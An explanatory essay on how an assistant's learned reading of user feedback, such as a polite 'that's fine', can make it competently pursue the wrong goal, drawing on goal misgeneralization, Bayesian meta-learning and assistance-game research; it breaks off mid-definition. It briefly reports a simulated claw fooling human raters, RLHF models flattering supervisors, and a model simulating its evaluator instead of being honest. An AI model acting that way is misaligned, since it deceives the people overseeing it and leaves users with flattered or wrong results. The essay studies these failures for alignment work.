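# How a Learned Interpretation of Feedback Can Lead an Assistant to the Wrong Goal

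## Feedback, goals and learned interpretation

An AI assistant that adapts to its user has to infer what the user wants from their feedback. Feedback here means anything a user does that carries this information, such as giving a rating, making a correction, choosing between two drafts, or even staying silent. People who want different things can give the same feedback. Suppose an assistant drafts a cover letter and asks whether the tone works, and the user answers "that's fine." One user means that the letter is ready to send, while another, who finds open criticism rude, is politely expressing disappointment and hoping for a second attempt.

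How the assistant interprets those words depends largely on its training partners, meaning the people, programs or models that gave it feedback during training. If they wrote "fine" when they were pleased, the assistant may leave the letter alone for both users and write the next five in the same tone. The assistant's learned interpretation is its mapping from feedback to beliefs about the user's goal, and a person's signaling style is how their feedback depends on what they want. When the assistant applies an interpretation that suited one signaling style to a user with a different one, it can skillfully pursue a goal the user does not have.

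### Adapting within a conversation

Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and these usually stay fixed during a conversation. The model still behaves differently at the tenth message than at the first because each reply depends on all the text so far. A user who writes "shorter, please" changes later replies only by adding those two words to the model's input. Researchers call this kind of adaptation in-context learning.

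How a model responds to feedback added to its context depends on its weights, and therefore on its training. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes two leading commercial models that had each written a long explanation when the user replied, "be concise." One model shortened the explanation. The other promised to keep its responses concise from then on and left the explanation as it was. The instruction can be read either way, though most users would want the rewrite. Neither model's weights changed during the exchange, so the two must have already differed in how they interpret such feedback.

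*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team at Google DeepMind, describes training for this skill as two nested loops. The inner loop is a single dialogue in which a student model attempts a mathematics problem, a teacher model that has private access to the solution comments on the attempt, and the student tries again. The outer loop runs over many such dialogues. The student receives a reward of 1 if it reaches a valid solution within the turn limit and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts its weights so that the habits behind successful dialogues become more common. This is a form of meta-learning, which means training across many tasks so that a system gets better at learning each new one.

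The outer loop does not specify what comments mean. The student sees the conversation but not the teacher's private knowledge, and the reward depends only on the solution, so the student benefits from interpreting comments in whatever way leads to correct solutions with that teacher. Cook and colleagues keep the teacher's policy fixed throughout, so the resulting interpretation could be quite specific to the training set-up. In both DeepMind papers the dialogue ends as soon as the answer is right, so the teacher comments only on wrong answers, and Klissarov and colleagues note that the mere presence of feedback then works like a reward signal. A student could come to treat any comment as a sign of error, and its training would not discourage this. The set-up allows this, but some evidence points the other way. Cook and colleagues found that students trained on corrections also improved on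 tasks where the other party revealed the problem bit by bit, a kind of feedback absent from their training.

### Interpretations that a designer writes

An assistant need not learn its interpretation. A designer can write one down, and for years most research on learning goals from people did so. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a single formula covers many kinds of feedback. It treats feedback as a choice c from a set of options. A "grounding function" ψ translates each option into behavior of the robot, and a reward function r, which stands for the person's goal, scores that behavior. The probability that the person picks c is then

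P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all the options c′. The number β expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options differ by 1 in reward, a person with β = 1 picks the better one about 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 about 95%. Bayes' rule turns the formula around, so that an observed choice makes some goals more probable and others less.

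Switching a robot off is feedback that can be interpreted as a choice, even though it does not look like one. The person could press the button to halt the robot or do nothing and let it finish what it had begun. Pressing the button is therefore evidence that the person prefers halting to finishing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents this approach, the Boltzmann model, as a common way to link human feedback to reward.

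Anyone can inspect a written formula and object to it, but it also fails in predictable ways. Jeon and colleagues warn that a designer may get the set of options wrong when the person never sees an explicit list. For example, a designer might assume that a user who answered "that's fine" had chosen it over "this is bad," when the user would never have considered saying "this is bad" and had passed over "this is lovely." A wrong formula can leave people worse off than having no assistant at all. This happened in some simulations for *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), where the people being helped were still discovering their own preferences but the assistant assumed they already chose almost optimally.

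The obvious response is to learn the interpretation from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this early on in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An assistant that treats every human error as random cannot tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later. In one version of their method, a neural network first learned how simulated demonstrators plan from tasks with known goals, then inferred the goals behind behavior on other tasks. Learning how the demonstrators plan worked better than making a wrong assumption about it, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and that loss outweighed the gain. This result is specific to small navigation problems and the networks of 2019. Researchers have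 continued to use the general approach of training a system where the goals are known, then applying what it learned to people whose goals are unknown.

### Assistance games

Much of the theory uses a formal model of helping called an assistance game. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same payoff, which depends on a goal that only the human knows. The assistant can base its actions only on what both have done so far, so it must work out the goal from the human's behavior. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method in which annotators compare a model's outputs and training favors the kind they prefer. Annotators can be fooled into approving unhelpful outputs, but the payoff in an assistance game depends on the true goal, so the assistant gains nothing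 by fooling anyone.

Players who share a payoff have no conflict of interest, but they can still misunderstand each other. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study players who have no common language and must learn what each other's actions signal, while those actions also do useful work. They prove that efficient algorithms can achieve, in the long run, at least a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the payoff that the best joint strategy would have achieved, and that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The result is encouraging, but it assumes that the assistant sees the payoff after every round, and an assistant that misinterprets a user's "that's fine" doesn't get that information.

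To train an assistant in one of these games, a person or a model has to play the human. Laidlaw and colleagues used a version of Minecraft in which the assistant helps to build a house without seeing the plan. In one of their examples, the assistant makes the walls too tall, the human breaks a single block, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the rest. The assistant learned to link a broken block to the height of a wall by playing with a model of a human builder, without anyone writing that rule. The researchers tried eight such models and scored each by cross-entropy, where a lower number means better prediction of what real people did. A model close to the Boltzmann formula scored 12.2, and another near-optimal builder scored 6.9. Models that imitated recorded people did far better, scoring around 2, using data from 18 sessions with five people. The final choice was a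 hybrid of imitation and planning, because pure imitators built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues note that an assistant could do badly with real people if it fails to understand how they communicate.

In an interview with Daniel Filan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped develop the framework, described the human as encoding a goal into actions and the robot as decoding it. If the two codes do not match, the result can be arbitrarily bad, and under many codes a small discrepancy could make the robot minimize what the human wants. He compared this with a robot that simply learns from watching people go about their business. That robot assumes little more than that people do roughly what they want, so it is hard to mislead badly. But it also learns less from each action, and communicating more would require closer agreement about the code.

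### Goal misgeneralization

The literature has a name for a system that stays skilled and pursues the wrong thing. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, set three conditions:

1. The system behaves well in its training setting and badly in a new one, without further training in between.
2. It visibly keeps its capabilities in the new setting.
3. An observer can attribute a goal to it there, meaning some non-trivial task at which it performs almost optimally.

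Saying that a system has a goal in this sense describes its behavior. The system need not represent the goal internally or desire anything.

The standard example is now historical and involves a small game-playing network that has little in common with a current assistant. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left and dodges enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for getting the coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put coins in random places, the agent generally ran past them and carried on to the end, still dodging enemies. It was competently doing something other than getting the coin, whereas in a capability failure it would have lost the ability to act competently and might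 have died or got stuck. The reward had been correct throughout, but training had never distinguished getting the coin from going right.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The original levels already had different obstacles and layouts, but that variety did not help because the coin's position never changed. Training partners may present the same problem. If a thousand simulated users have different tasks but all signal in the same way, the variety of tasks may not help the assistant learn to interpret other signaling styles.

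Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that had learned to follow a helpful partner and kept following a misleading one, which is closer to an assistant's situation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes this failure in assistants as one where the system does not break entirely and may still pursue some goal competently. In the cover letter example, the goal we could attribute to the assistant would be something like "do what a training partner would have wanted by these words." Pursuing that goal amounts to helping the user when the user is a training partner, but not when it is the polite user.

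An assistant that misreads polite users may have learned the wrong goal, or it may simply be bad at understanding polite people, which would be a capability failure. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization offers a way to tell which. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task if quick tuning, which can be as little as a change of prompt, gets it to do the task well. Suppose someone adds the sentence "this user says 'fine' when disappointed" to the prompt. If the assistant at once offers a better draft, it already had the ability but was using it for something else because of how it interpreted feedback. If it still does badly, the problem is capability. Langosco and colleagues do not require this ability in their definition, so some cases count as goal misgeneralization for them but not for Shah and colleagues.

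*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a system that plans with two learned models, one that predicts what its actions will cause and one that scores the outcomes. Better prediction should reduce incompetence, but it also makes the system more effective at reaching the wrong outcome if the scoring is biased. An assistant with a mistaken view of what its user wants might therefore get worse for that user as it becomes more capable.

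### Other causes of the same behavior

An assistant can fail a user in much the same way for reasons unrelated to a learned interpretation, three of which are easy to confuse with it.

The training reward may have been wrong. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera. This looked like grasping to the people giving the rewards, so their feedback was incorrect. In goal misgeneralization, as Shah and colleagues define it, the feedback is correct but underspecified, so more than one goal fits it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization, and that a model may learn to simulate its evaluator instead of being honest even if every evaluation during training was right. In principle, the two cases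 can be distinguished by how well the assistant serves its training partners. An assistant trained on a wrong reward may serve even them badly, while one that learned the wrong interpretation of correct feedback serves them well but fails other people.

Feedback also contains random errors, as when users click the wrong button or tired annotators pick the worse answer. These errors tend to cancel out as feedback accumulates, and β in the Boltzmann formula accounts for them. The polite user's "that's fine" is misleading in the same way every time, so more of it makes the assistant more confident in the wrong conclusion. The two kinds of error can be difficult to tell apart after the fact. For example, InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected that it had learned to be informative from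 harmless questions and did the same with harmful ones. But one of its developers guessed that annotators had disagreed about such answers, which would have made the rewards noisy, and Shah's team did not settle which explanation was right.

Flattery differs from misinterpreting feedback. Larger models trained with RLHF tend to match their answers to a supervisor's stated views regardless of truth, a behavior that Ngo and colleagues group with exploiting the supervisor's biases. A flatterer may understand its user perfectly well, and a better understanding helps it flatter. In the cover letter example, an assistant that sought approval and recognized the polite user's disappointment would hurry to produce a new draft, whereas the assistant with the misfitting interpretation sees nothing to fix.

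Real systems may combine several of these causes. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey of the field, cautions that in specific cases it can be hard to distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward hacking, which is the exploitation of a flawed reward. A bad outcome for one user is not enough to show which cause was responsible.

### Four links

A learned interpretation explains why an assistant pursued the wrong goal only if four conditions hold, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

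1. **The interpretation is learned.** Training must change what the assistant does in response to the same feedback.
2. **It depends on the training partners.** Otherwise similar assistants, trained with partners who signal differently, should respond differently to the same feedback.
3. **Users signal differently from those partners.** This is a fact about people, and an experiment on assistants alone cannot establish it.
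4. **The assistant then competently serves a wrong goal.** Here a study has to know what the user wanted, and has to rule out that the assistant was merely confused.

Few studies test all four together. The "be concise" comparison, for instance, suggests that models learn different interpretations, but the two commercial models differed in too many ways to trace the difference to their training partners. A survey of how annotators express approval could show that signaling styles vary, but not that any assistant is sensitive to the variation.

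## Why training does not settle what feedback means

The assistant in the cover letter example learned how to interpret "that's fine" from the reward it earned with its training partners. We can use notation to show how far that reward determines the assistant's treatment of a new user.

### Reward averaged over training partners

Let g be a user's goal, s their signaling style and f their feedback, which may be one reply or a whole conversation's worth. A user with goal g and style s produces feedback f with probability P(f | g, s). Among the training partners, goals occur with frequency p(g) and styles with frequency q(s), and for simplicity we can assume that the two are unrelated. The assistant answers feedback f with an action π(f) and receives a reward R(g, π(f)), which is high when the action suits the goal. Its average reward in training is then

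J(π) = Σ_s q(s) Σ_g p(g) Σ_f P(f | g, s) · R(g, π(f))

If no training partner had the new user's style, q(s) is zero for that style, and its terms drop out of the sum. Two assistants that respond the same way to all the feedback the training partners produced therefore get the same score, no matter how differently they would treat the new user.

Suppose one assistant interprets "fine" as approval from everyone, while another interprets it as disappointment from people who apologize before commenting and as approval from everyone else. If no training partner ever apologized first, the two assistants would earn equal reward in every training conversation, and more conversations with the same partners would not distinguish them. Which of the two a network comes to resemble depends on other things, such as its architecture or what it learned earlier. CoinRun had the same ambiguity, because training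 did not distinguish getting the coin from running to the right.

Now suppose the new user gives no such cue and writes exactly what a training partner might have written. The reward then does favor a particular interpretation. For feedback f, the best action maximizes Σ_g p(g) · P̄(f | g) · R(g, a), where P̄(f | g) = Σ_s q(s) · P(f | g, s) is the probability of that feedback averaged over the partners' styles. An assistant that maximizes this sum has learned what the words meant for the people it trained with, but even after flawless training, that meaning would be wrong for someone who uses them differently.

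Styles can differ in actions as well as words. A literal human acts to achieve the goal, while a pedagogic human acts to teach it, so the same action can support different conclusions about the goal depending on which human takes it.

### Three replies of "fine"

To see how large the error can be, suppose that training partners write "fine" with probability 0.8 when they are satisfied and 0.1 when they are not. The new user writes it with probability 0.3 when satisfied and 0.6 when not, perhaps because this person praises good work warmly and tends to use "fine" for work they would rather not discuss. The assistant initially treats satisfaction and dissatisfaction as equally likely, and it treats the replies as independent given the user's style and whether the user is satisfied.

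By Bayes' rule, each "fine" multiplies the odds of satisfaction by the ratio of the two probabilities. For a training partner the ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, so three "fine"s give odds of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 to 1 in favor of satisfaction. For the new user the ratio is 0.3 / 0.6 = ½, so the correct odds are 1 to 8, and the assistant is almost certain that the user is satisfied when the user probably isn't.

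Now let 5% of the training partners have the new user's style. Each partner keeps one style throughout a conversation, so we average the probability of all three replies together:

- satisfied: 0.95 × 0.8³ + 0.05 × 0.3³ = 0.48775
- not satisfied: 0.95 × 0.1³ + 0.05 × 0.6³ = 0.01175

The odds fall to about 41.5 to 1, a twelvefold improvement that may not change what the assistant does. Suppose leaving a disappointed user with a bad letter is five times as bad as writing a needless new draft. The assistant should then leave the letter alone whenever the odds that the user is satisfied exceed 5 to 1, and 41.5 to 1 is still well above that. About a third of the training partners would need to have the new style before three "fine"s led the assistant to offer another draft.

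The assistant's reasoning is sound. If users arrive in the same proportions as the training partners, 41 to 1 is the right conclusion from three "fine"s. Acting on it then serves most people well but works badly for the minority whose style is rare.

### Why more feedback can make it worse

A longer conversation does not correct the error. A dissatisfied user of the new style writes "fine" in six replies out of ten on average, and something else in the other four. An assistant trained only on the original partners multiplies its odds that the user is satisfied by 8 for each "fine" and by 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, for each other reply. Six "fine" replies and four others together multiply the odds by about 639, so the assistant typically becomes more confident that the user is satisfied as the conversation continues.

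| Replies from a dissatisfied user of the new style | Odds of satisfaction, no partner with this style | Odds of satisfaction, 5% of partners with this style | Correct odds if the style is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, all "fine" | 512 to 1 | 41 to 1 | 1 to 8 |
| 10, of which 6 "fine" | 639 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 | 1 to 6.8 |
| 30, of which 18 "fine" | 261 million to 1 | 1 to 1.2 | 1 to 318 |

The same assistant also misjudges satisfied users of this style. They write "fine" only three times in ten, and after ten such replies the assistant puts the odds that they are unhappy at 73 to 1.

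With 5% of partners sharing the style, the assistant recovers, because 60% "fine" is an unlikely rate for either a satisfied or a dissatisfied partner with the common style. But it needs about thirty replies to return to even odds, and after fifty the odds are only about 10 to 1 in favor of the right conclusion. Few people would comment on a cover letter fifty times. An unbroken run of "fine" would never correct the assistant, because satisfied partners with the common style are more likely to produce such a run than dissatisfied partners with the rare one.

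The figure of 261 million should not be taken literally, because real replies depend on one another. Somebody who has written "fine" twice may write it a third time from habit, so each new reply carries less information than the calculation assumes. Correcting for this would make confidence grow more slowly, but in the same direction.

### What meta-trained networks learn

The calculation assumed an assistant that applies Bayes' rule. Neural networks have no such rule built in, but there is good reason to think that meta-training pushes them toward it. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the theoretical argument. A training program picks a source at random, generates a sequence from it and penalizes the network for poor predictions of each next item. The network never sees which source was picked. The strategy with the lowest average penalty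 is to weigh all the training sources by how well they fit the sequence so far, which is what Bayes' rule prescribes. The paper calls the result amortized inference, because training does the calculation in advance and stores it in the weights. The network then adapts to a new sequence through its memory alone. In the paper's coin-tossing example, the pattern of a small network's memory states closely resembled a table of how many heads and tails it had seen.

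Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on fourteen small tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, and four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs. Across ten training runs per task, the trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal Bayesian agents. Networks with access to only a short stretch of the past did much worse on some tasks because they could not hold enough information.

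In one coin task, every bias of the coin was equally common in training, while in another, most coins favored tails. After three heads in a row, the optimal predicted probability of another head is 4/5 in the first task and 4/9 in the second. Networks that match these predictions respond differently to the same evidence because they trained on different coins. This supports the first two of the four links, that training shapes the interpretation of feedback and that the interpretation depends on the training partners, but only by analogy, since a coin has no goal.

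Ortega and colleagues also prove a guarantee that would protect the new user if it applied. Over a whole sequence, the ideal network's prediction loss exceeds that of a predictor that knew the true source from the start by at most log(1/P), where P is the share of that source in training. For a user, the source is a combination of style and goal. If 5% of partners have the style and half of them are dissatisfied, P is 0.025 and the limit is about 5.3 bits, however long the conversation lasts. If the style never occurred in training, P is zero and there is no limit. Ortega and colleagues' proof assumes that the true source is among those in training, and they list generalization beyond those sources as an open challenge. They also warn that strategies trained to minimize average loss are brittle when the model of the world is wrong.

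A person who met an odd new client might notice the oddness and proceed carefully, but an ideal Bayesian agent has no separate response to unfamiliar situations. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), such agents act in new situations "as if the uncertainty were known." The paper also describes changes to meta-training that make agents sensitive to ambiguity, so this confidence comes from the usual training objective and designers can change it.

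This theory may fit a real assistant only approximately. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) restates the result for in-context learning, provided that the network is expressive enough and training fully converges. Large models may not meet either condition exactly. Even small systems can have trouble with sequences longer than those in training. The networks of Mikulik and colleagues trained on 20 steps and still worked at 30, but *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) found that every model it tested got worse beyond its training length. An assistant trained on short dialogues might have similar trouble with a user who reveals their style slowly.

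### When variety in training helps

Real networks also depart from the theory in a more encouraging way. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next output in a sequence of input-output examples. Each output was a weighted sum of the eight numbers in its input, plus some noise, and each sequence had its own hidden list of eight weights. The researchers varied how many different lists of weights appeared in training and then tested the networks on new lists.

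With up to about 64 lists, the transformer behaved like a Bayesian method that assumes every problem uses one of those lists. It did as well as possible on the familiar lists and poorly on new ones. As the number of lists grew, it did better on new ones than that Bayesian method would have. Past a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 lists, it came to match ridge regression, a standard statistical method that was optimal for the full range of possible lists, even though relying on the familiar lists would have given a lower training loss.

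Above the threshold, training on more sequences from the same lists made the network better at new problems, but below it, the extra sequences fit the network more closely to those lists. Smaller transformers below their own threshold approached the general method early in training and then moved away from it. If signaling styles work similarly, a developer who adds a million conversations with the same few simulated partners could make an assistant worse for everyone else.

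Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, asked how widely the training problems must be spread. Each problem was again a list of weights, this time ten of them, pictured as a point on a sphere. Training problems came only from a cap around one pole, and the researchers widened the cap in steps of 15 degrees, measured from the pole to the edge. Transformers trained on caps narrower than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Beyond about 120 degrees, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. Noise in the outputs raised this threshold to about 135 degrees, but the depth of the network did not affect it.

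This is less impressive than it first appears, because the transformers became fully general only when training already covered most of the possible problems. A cap of 120 degrees contains about 94% of the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. In three dimensions, where the transition came at about the same angle, it contains 75%. But from 45 degrees upward, the transformers already did better on distant problems than an ideal Bayesian confined to the cap could have done.

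Goddard and colleagues also found that, given only a few examples, networks trained on narrow caps outperformed ordinary least squares, the standard general-purpose method, on problems from inside those caps. An assistant typically gets only a few pieces of feedback from a user. If its training partners all signal alike, a specialized interpretation may well be more useful than a general one, so training would tend to favor it.

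Both results are hard to apply to signaling styles. In both experiments the hidden weights change from one problem to the next, but the examples always relate to the weights in the same way. Without noise, enough examples determine the answer, whichever problems the network trained on. The experiments therefore resemble a group of users who want different things but all express themselves alike. If a user has a new style, the same evidence can support a different answer. Goddard and colleagues distinguish this kind of change from the one they studied and cite earlier experiments by Yadlowsky and colleagues in which transformers largely failed when the mapping from data to answers changed, even after varied training.

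The results are more encouraging for an assistant that sometimes finds out what the user wanted. Suppose the user writes "fine" and then rewrites the opening paragraph by hand. The assistant can now pair the word with what the user thought of the draft, much as the regression networks had inputs paired with outputs. Training with enough different styles might teach it a general method for working out a style from such pairs. Nobody knows how many styles would be enough, and the thresholds for weighted sums can't be used to estimate the number.

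### Separating values from behavior

An assistant cannot determine what a user values from behavior alone, however long it watches. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which captures what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behavior and includes all the person's biases and habits. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R), meaning what the person does in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows this policy perfectly, so more data would not help.

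Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. They prove this with a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. So everything the person does is consistent with every possible set of values. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function it cannot rule out under which the loss would be at least half the worst possible loss.

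A natural reply is that such planners are contrived and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. On this measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The person values nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- The person values performing exactly the actions they perform, and does so.
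- The person hates exactly those actions, and always picks what they hate most.

Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation also adds almost no complexity. If a planner p with values R produces the behavior, so does the reversed planner with values −R, because the two reversals cancel. A user who likes the letter and says what they mean behaves just like one who dislikes it and always says the opposite of what they mean. In the notation used above, the probabilities 0.8 and 0.1 for one user become 0.1 and 0.8 for the other, and the assistant cannot distinguish the two users from any number of replies.

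The mathematics is sound, but the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, and the result holds only for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also claim that the explanation a sensible person would give is more complex than the absurd ones, but they support this with qualitative arguments. They point out, for example, that a full account of a person's biases has to specify how strong each one is and when it applies, and that people from different cultures judge the same behavior differently.

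People can infer what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about likely values and about what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. An assistant's learned interpretation plays a similar role. During training, the reward depends on what the partner wanted, so the assistant receives information about goals as well as behavior, and the theorem does not prevent it from learning how the two are related. With a new user, the assistant no longer receives that information about goals. It applies what it learned about other people, and it cannot tell from the user's behavior alone if this is a mistake.

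The theorem does not show that a misread user is beyond help, because it allows every conceivable planner, including the perverse ones. If we assume that people are never systematically perverse, or that they usually mean explicit statements such as "I didn't like it", behavior becomes informative again. But what we infer then depends on the assumption, which has to fit the user.

### Conditions for learning from language feedback

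Language seems to solve this problem, because users can explain what is wrong. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an assistant can gain from explanations and what it needs in order to benefit. In the paper's model, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives feedback in words. The agent has to find actions with high reward, but it never sees the rewards. It considers a set of hypotheses about the situation, such as "the user enjoys fantasy films from this century."

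The gains can be very large. Suppose the agent must find a hidden sequence of five steps, with ten options for each. If feedback reveals only whether the whole sequence is right, the difficulty is on the order of 10⁵, or 100,000. If feedback identifies the first wrong step, the difficulty drops to the order of 50, and if it also corrects that step, to the order of 5.

Their guarantee rests on three assumptions:

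1. The true hypothesis is in the agent's set, and the agent knows what reward each hypothesis implies for each action.
2. The agent has a "verifier," a procedure that scores how badly a hypothesis conflicts with a piece of feedback.
3. The feedback is unbiased, which means that the true hypothesis has the lowest average conflict score, or ties for it.

The third assumption is about the feedback and the verifier together, and it fails for the new user. A simple verifier that fits the training partners gives the hypothesis "dissatisfied" a penalty of 1 whenever the user writes "fine," and gives "satisfied" a penalty of 1 whenever the user writes anything else. For a dissatisfied training partner, the true hypothesis has an average penalty of 0.1 and the false one 0.9. For a dissatisfied user of the new style, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so the feedback is biased even though the user has been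 consistent.

HELiX, the algorithm that Xu and colleagues propose, discards hypotheses whose average penalty exceeds the lowest average by more than a set tolerance. Once the tolerance is smaller than the gap of 0.2, enough feedback will normally lead it to discard the true hypothesis. It stops exploring when the same action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, so in this example it would settle on leaving the letter alone. Xu and colleagues allow for small errors in the verifier, but not for one large enough to change which hypothesis scores best.

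The hypotheses could include the user's style, so that the agent compares "satisfied and direct" with "dissatisfied and polite." The framework permits this because a hypothesis can describe how feedback is produced as well as what the user likes. The verifier can then judge each combination fairly. However, two combinations may predict exactly the same feedback but call for different actions, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pairs. The guarantee's measure of difficulty then becomes infinite, and the guarantee is vacuous. Verbal feedback helps when it rules out some of these combinations, and "the opening paragraph is too stiff" rules out many more than "fine" does.

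Xu and colleagues tested HELiX with a 2024 language model on Battleship and Minesweeper, where it beat ordinary step-by-step prompting. In those games the feedback describes the state of the board, so the results provide little evidence about people whose words mean different things.

A more cautious approach is to treat an interpretation as a guess and test it before relying on it. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) does this with a method called TRACE. In a film recommendation task with at most 20 attempts, one version of TRACE succeeded 73% of the time, against at most 42% for the prompting methods it was compared with. When the experimenters corrupted what it had extracted from the feedback, it also held up better than simply accumulating conclusions. This depended on reliably detecting false guesses. With a polite user, the evidence against a guess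 may be another "that's fine," which the assistant can misread in the same way.

### Does pretraining already supply the right styles?

The strongest reason to doubt that any of this matters in practice is that a modern assistant's language model learns to predict a vast amount of text before it meets any training partner. All kinds of people wrote that text, which includes novels full of insincere compliments and advice columns about what a colleague's "fine" really meant. Perhaps the model has already learned every ordinary signaling style from it, and q(s) is never zero.

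This is a good objection to the extreme version of the argument. If a style has any weight, the limit on prediction loss is finite and the assistant can eventually adapt. Raventós and colleagues also offer some support, suggesting that if their finding carries over to language models, these models may handle many tasks quite unlike their training text once that text is varied enough. But they call it an open question whether it does, partly because nobody knows how to divide a large body of text into tasks and count them.

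The objection is weaker against the rest of the argument. In the example, the assistant still ended up at 41 to 1 in the wrong direction when 5% of partners had the right style. The result depends on how much influence a style has when the assistant reads this user's reply, and having met the style somewhere in a trillion words does not guarantee it much weight. Text also seldom records what its writer privately wanted. A model can learn from novels that "fine" sometimes hides disappointment without learning how often it does when someone is reviewing a cover letter.

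Later training can then change the weights. If the reward comes from partners who use "fine" to mean approval, training favors whatever makes the assistant act on that reading. Continued training on too narrow a range can have this effect, as it did when the small transformers approached a general method and then lost it. But they started from random weights, and a model that begins with broad knowledge might keep more of it.

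Evidence from large models is indirect. Klissarov and colleagues gave GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models repeated hints from a teacher on hard problems in mathematics, coding and reasoning. All four models still failed many problems after several rounds, though the larger Gemini models generally did better than the smaller ones. So broad pretraining had not made these models fully able to use even explicit corrections. But the study tested only 2025 models, and the hints were plain statements from one kind of teacher. Because the problems were hard, the failures could reflect limited mathematical ability as much as a misreading of feedback.

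Pretraining probably does make a wrong interpretation easier to repair, because a language model may already know a style such as polite disappointment. A one-sentence hint in its prompt may then be enough to make it favor that style, while a network that had never encountered the style would need many examples to learn it. Without a hint or other cue, the model has to infer the style from the replies, and in the example it took about thirty replies just to get back to even odds.

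## Literal and pedagogic interpretation, in theory and with human teachers

People often convey more than their words literally state. Suppose the user reads the cover letter and answers, "The second paragraph is good." They could just as easily have praised the whole letter, so a listener may suspect that the other paragraphs are weak. Linguists use the term "pragmatic inference" for this kind of reasoning about why a speaker chose one signal over the alternatives.

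An assistant that uses pragmatic inference learns more from the same feedback, but only if the speaker chose the words with a listener in mind. A user who stopped reading after the second paragraph implied nothing about the rest. An assistant can therefore read too much or too little into a remark. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse.

Designers wrote the interpretations used by the robots and other learning systems in this section. The results show the harm a mismatch causes, and the studies of people show how one could arise, but neither shows that training produces one.

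### Grass and pavement

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot watches a person walk to a destination and tries to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal person has no reason to prefer either route and picks one at random, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to teach the robot the rule.

Suppose the robot starts at even odds that the grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and such a person would take the pavement half the time if the grass were allowed and every time if it were not. The robot therefore lowers the probability that the grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching, so it concludes that the grass is certainly off limits. That conclusion is far too strong if the person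 was literal. If a literal robot watches a teacher, its conclusion is too weak but in the right direction.

Milli and Dragan define the four characters one after another, each in terms of the one before. For demonstrations d and a reward function r, with all goals equally likely at the start, the definitions are:

- **Literal human, H0:** P(d | r) ∝ exp(r(d))
- **Literal robot, R0:** P(r | d) ∝ the probability that H0 gives d when the goal is r
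- **Pedagogic human, H1:** P(d | r) ∝ the probability that R0 assigns to r after seeing d
- **Pedagogic robot, R1:** P(r | d) ∝ the probability that H1 gives d when the goal is r

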